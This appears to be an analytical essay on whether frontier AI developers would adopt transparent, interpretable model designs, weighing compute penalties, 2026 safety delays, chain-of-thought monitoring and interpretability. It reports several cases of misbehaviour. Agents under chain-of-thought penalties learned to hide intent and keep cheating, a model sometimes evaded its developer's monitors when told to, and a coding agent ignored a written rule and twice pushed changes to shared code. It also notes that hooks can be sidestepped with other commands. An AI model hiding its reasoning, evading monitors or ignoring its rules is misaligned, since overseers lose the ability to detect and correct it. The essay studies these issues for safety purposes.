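| Return | Compute, unconstrained | Compute, transparent | m | Delay, 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 months |
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 3 | 8 months |
| 80 | 100 | 500 | 5 | 1 year |

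If m stayed at 2 in every row, the penalty would be constant. If the transparent policy levelled off at a return of 70, no amount of compute would raise it to 80, and the formula for the delay would not apply.

The tasks must be hard enough that neither policy reaches the maximum score. Any two policies that score 21 on Pong look equal, even if one might be much better at a harder game. The range of training and search budgets also matters, because the Atari programs of Ahmed and colleagues did much better against briefly trained PPO networks than against networks trained for longer. Nobody knows how the programs would have done with a longer search.

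The researchers would also have to check that the larger transparent policies were still readable. At every size, they could give people a fixed amount of time to predict the policy's next action or find a planted fault. Without such a test, a design could appear to lose less performance with scale simply because it had become more opaque.

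## Whether frontier developers would adopt transparent designs

A frontier developer that made its main model readable would probably have to release a weaker model than its rivals, or spend more compute and release it later. In return, it might find faults sooner and satisfy regulators more easily. The choice also depends on what rivals do and how well cheaper methods of supervising ordinary networks work. In 2026 developers accepted delays of weeks or months for safety, but the most thoroughly readable language models would set them back by years.

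### The alignment tax

In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) discusses the "alignment tax", the cost of insisting on AI systems that are trying to do what people want. According to the EA Forum's entry *Alignment tax*, he distinguishes two responses. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers or helping a group of them coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or making existing ones easier to align.

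markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If aligning a system costs all of its performance, the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. They expect the truth to lie in between, where adoption depends on who pays.

Lost performance is only part of the burden of adopting a transparent policy. A readable policy can still pursue the wrong goal, as the Pong decision tree did when it followed its opponent, and developers then have to do further work to fix it.

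An invented example shows why competition from monitoring matters. Suppose a readable model would prevent 100 units of harm, 30 of which the developer would have borne. Monitoring an ordinary model would prevent 60% of the harm at a cost of 5 units. Monitoring is then worth 30 × 0.6 − 5 = 13 to the developer, so the readable model is the better choice only if it costs less than 30 − 13 = 17. If the developer bore all the harm, the limit would be 45.

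If a readable model costs 30 units, which is more than the developer will accept but less than the harm the model prevents, the developer won't build it. But if 20 of those units come from losing customers to rivals, a rule that binds every developer would cut the cost to 10, and the same company would adopt the design.

### What developers have given up so far

Anthropic has made almost the same argument about its own conduct. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The version of 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest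 protections would set the pace".

The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones.

Since then, developers have accepted more disruption than the revision would suggest. In August, OpenAI tightened security for work on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. It said a significant number of Astra workloads would stay paused until they met the new standard.

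Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He calls the delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News's *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety and related teams, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which offsets some of the delay.

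We can compare these delays with the extra compute that transparent designs need by reversing the earlier conversion. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, a delay of t years is equivalent to needing m = 5^t times as much compute.

| Delay | Length | Equivalent m |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before using a new frontier model for capability research | 14 days | 1.06 |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining | at least 6 weeks | 1.2 |
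| Pause before using a new model to develop the next, which Amodei suggests Congress require | 60 to 90 days | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Anthropic's holding back of its Mythos model, February to June 2026 | about 4 months | 1.7 |
| Weight-sparse models, as estimated by Gao and colleagues | 2.9 to 4.3 years | 100 to 1,000 |

None of the first four delays was for readability, and each is temporary, whereas a model that needs more compute for every answer needs it for as long as it runs. The table therefore probably overstates the permanent penalty these companies would accept. Even so, the gap between 1.7 and 100 is too wide for such corrections to matter much.

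Outsiders also can't check most of these dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Its author still believes the schedule changed, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

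In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development across the whole frontier. Six companies signed a White House accord on safety practices in September, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. At the start of December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to an Axios column that Ya Libnan reposted as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

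### Reading the model's written reasoning

Developers already have one easy substitute for a transparent model, which is to monitor a language model's chain of thought. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100, which limits how much it can compute in one pass. For harder problems, it writes intermediate results as text, the chain of thought, and reads them back in for the next step. People or other AI systems can also read this text and look for signs of misbehaviour.

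According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, developers introduced written reasoning purely to raise capability, and it happened to help safety. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, likewise calls it lucky that, on difficult tasks, the architecture forces models to put some of their reasoning into words. The text works a little like a concept bottleneck, in that long calculations have to pass through readable text, although the network that writes each word is still opaque. In Christiano's terms, the alignment tax was negative, and reasoning models spread without anyone sacrificing performance for safety.

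Developers give something up to keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring, and OpenAI's researchers have used the phrase "monitorability tax" for two different sacrifices. In *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper, the tax is the improvement a developer forgoes by not training directly on the chain of thought. Penalising suspicious reasoning made agents more capable and better aligned at first, but under heavy optimisation they learned to hide their intent and kept cheating.

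The later meaning of "tax" comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2025 with a set of tests for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore improve oversight by running a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. Particle News described the effect on capability as "modest" in its summary, *OpenAI publishes framework showing chain‑of‑thought monitoring bests output‑only oversight*. The tax is the extra computation. If the smaller model used 3 units of compute on a task that took the larger one 2, it would use 1.5 times as much compute.

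OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". The same document reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Written reasoning can leave out or disguise what drives an action, so monitoring it cannot guarantee that a developer will catch misbehaviour. OpenAI found Astra better aligned than Sol, but concluded that the company needs ways of auditing models that go beyond the chain of thought.

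### An architecture that saves compute and hides steps

Astra's design is the closest thing to a direct test of what a frontier developer does when efficiency and readability conflict. It uses recurrent depth, which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one so that the model does more computation before it writes each token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that a model with 100 layers that it uses twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory. But a model that does more computation between tokens can write down less of its reasoning.

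*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A developer that did without looping would then need 2 to 10 times as much compute for the same performance. These figures come from research models, and OpenAI hasn't said how much compute Astra saves. If even a 50% saving held for training at the frontier, giving it up would be equivalent to a delay of about five months, longer than any delay Anthropic accepted in 2026.

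OpenAI adopted the technique but says it limited its use to keep the model's reasoning readable. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the number of steps in Astra's computation for each token is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The company therefore seems to have given up some efficiency for readability, though outsiders can't tell how much.

It is also unclear how much of Astra's lower monitorability comes from the looping. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, argues that reusing layers doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning, and that making a model larger would also let it do more work without writing. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives other reasons for the decline. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving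 problems without writing anything.

Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because a rival could use the technique more heavily. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, made a similar point in October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that as long as companies rely on monitoring for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability. OpenAI disputed their account of the dismissals but agreed about monitorability, saying that preserving it "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

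Both sides were arguing about how to keep the readability that models happen to have. Designing a more readable network is a larger step. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have still given the clearest assessment of it from inside a frontier company, and they consider it infeasible to build frontier models with their sparse method.

### Studying the trained network

The other main substitute is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine a finished network's internal activity to work out what its parts compute. Like other post-hoc methods, it leaves the model and its performance unchanged, but it hasn't yet given developers much control. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* says the field has produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising a model's behaviour.

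Pachocki compares this work to neuroscience. He writes that researchers can discover small mechanisms inside a network, but that its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". He hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors with direct access to the network's internals.

Developers are starting to use interpretability methods during training. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs. Anthropic's leadership also treats such access as important. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it.

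A company can add an internal monitor to an existing model and remove it if it doesn't work. To use a transparent architecture, the company has to commit before pretraining, the most expensive stage, and finds out only afterwards whether the model is good enough to sell. If both approaches had the same expected benefits, most companies would try the monitor first.

### Narrow uses

A company can benefit from a transparent policy without making its whole model readable. The case is much stronger for bounded tasks, such as adjusting a turbine or checking whether a move is legal, where people can usually name the relevant inputs in advance and a transparent policy often performs nearly as well as an opaque one.

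A language model can write a program once, and a computer can then run it many times. The programs in *AutoHarness* played simple text games this way at almost no running cost. A company that needs the same kind of decision a million times a day could save money by replacing calls to a large model with a program, which its engineers could also read and test. The savings alone could lead developers to adopt such programs, as gains in capability led them to adopt written reasoning.

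Readable code can also limit what an opaque model does. *Same Song, New Ticker* describes running coding agents under a file of written rules. One agent ignored a rule in capital letters and twice sent its changes to the shared copy of the code. The piece concludes that "rules are requests and hooks in code are laws". A hook is a small program that runs before an action and can block it. A person can check a ten-line hook completely, even if nobody can read the model it limits. But a hook stops only the actions its author thought of, so one that blocks a command for sending files won't stop an agent that uses a different command.

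Regulated products are a third area where developers might adopt transparent designs. Suppose a manufacturer has to prove that a medical pump never exceeds a certain dose. If a decision tree with 30 leaves controls the pump, engineers can check 30 cases. If the tree performs 2% worse than a neural network but gets approval six months sooner, the manufacturer may well prefer the tree. Bastani and colleagues provided a small example of such a guarantee by proving that their corrected tree for simplified Pong could never lose. The advantage shrinks if the pump has to interpret camera images, because engineers would then have to verify the object extractor too.

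None of these uses would make a frontier model itself more transparent. A company could sell readable controllers and put hooks around its agents while its main model became harder to monitor.

### What would change the decision

A small, well-measured performance penalty would do the most to encourage adoption. Judging by evidence from 2026, a design that needed 1.1 or 1.2 times the compute to match a standard model would cause a delay within the range that at least one leading developer has accepted. Guide Labs' results for its concept module may be close to that ratio, but its matched runs were far smaller than a frontier model and included no reinforcement learning. A frontier developer could run a larger comparison for a small fraction of its training budget.

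A legal requirement to use transparent designs could remove the competitive disadvantage of adopting them. But the proposals under discussion wouldn't require readable architectures. Amodei suggests mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies and a pause before each new model is used to help develop the next. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, objects that large companies can absorb such fixed costs while makers of small custom models can't. A requirement to use transparent designs might instead burden large companies more, since small models with narrow tasks are the easiest to make readable. A national law would also leave foreign rivals free to use opaque models, and Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

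Pachocki has proposed a rule that could change the incentive more directly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that on 22 November he called for common limits on how capable models may become. Companies would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Under such a rule, a developer whose readable design met the milestone could gain a competitive advantage by building a more capable model. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it might apply, and a company might instead reach the milestone by monitoring an ordinary network better.

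The substitutes might also fail. In the invented example above, if monitoring prevented only 20% of the harm, it would be worth 1 to the developer instead of 13, and the most the developer would pay for a readable model would rise from 17 to 29, still slightly less than its cost of 30. A company in this position might first train more slowly, use less looping or keep a model for internal use, because none of these requires a new architecture. Pachocki already expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress, and he hopes to see voluntary slowdowns in the meantime.
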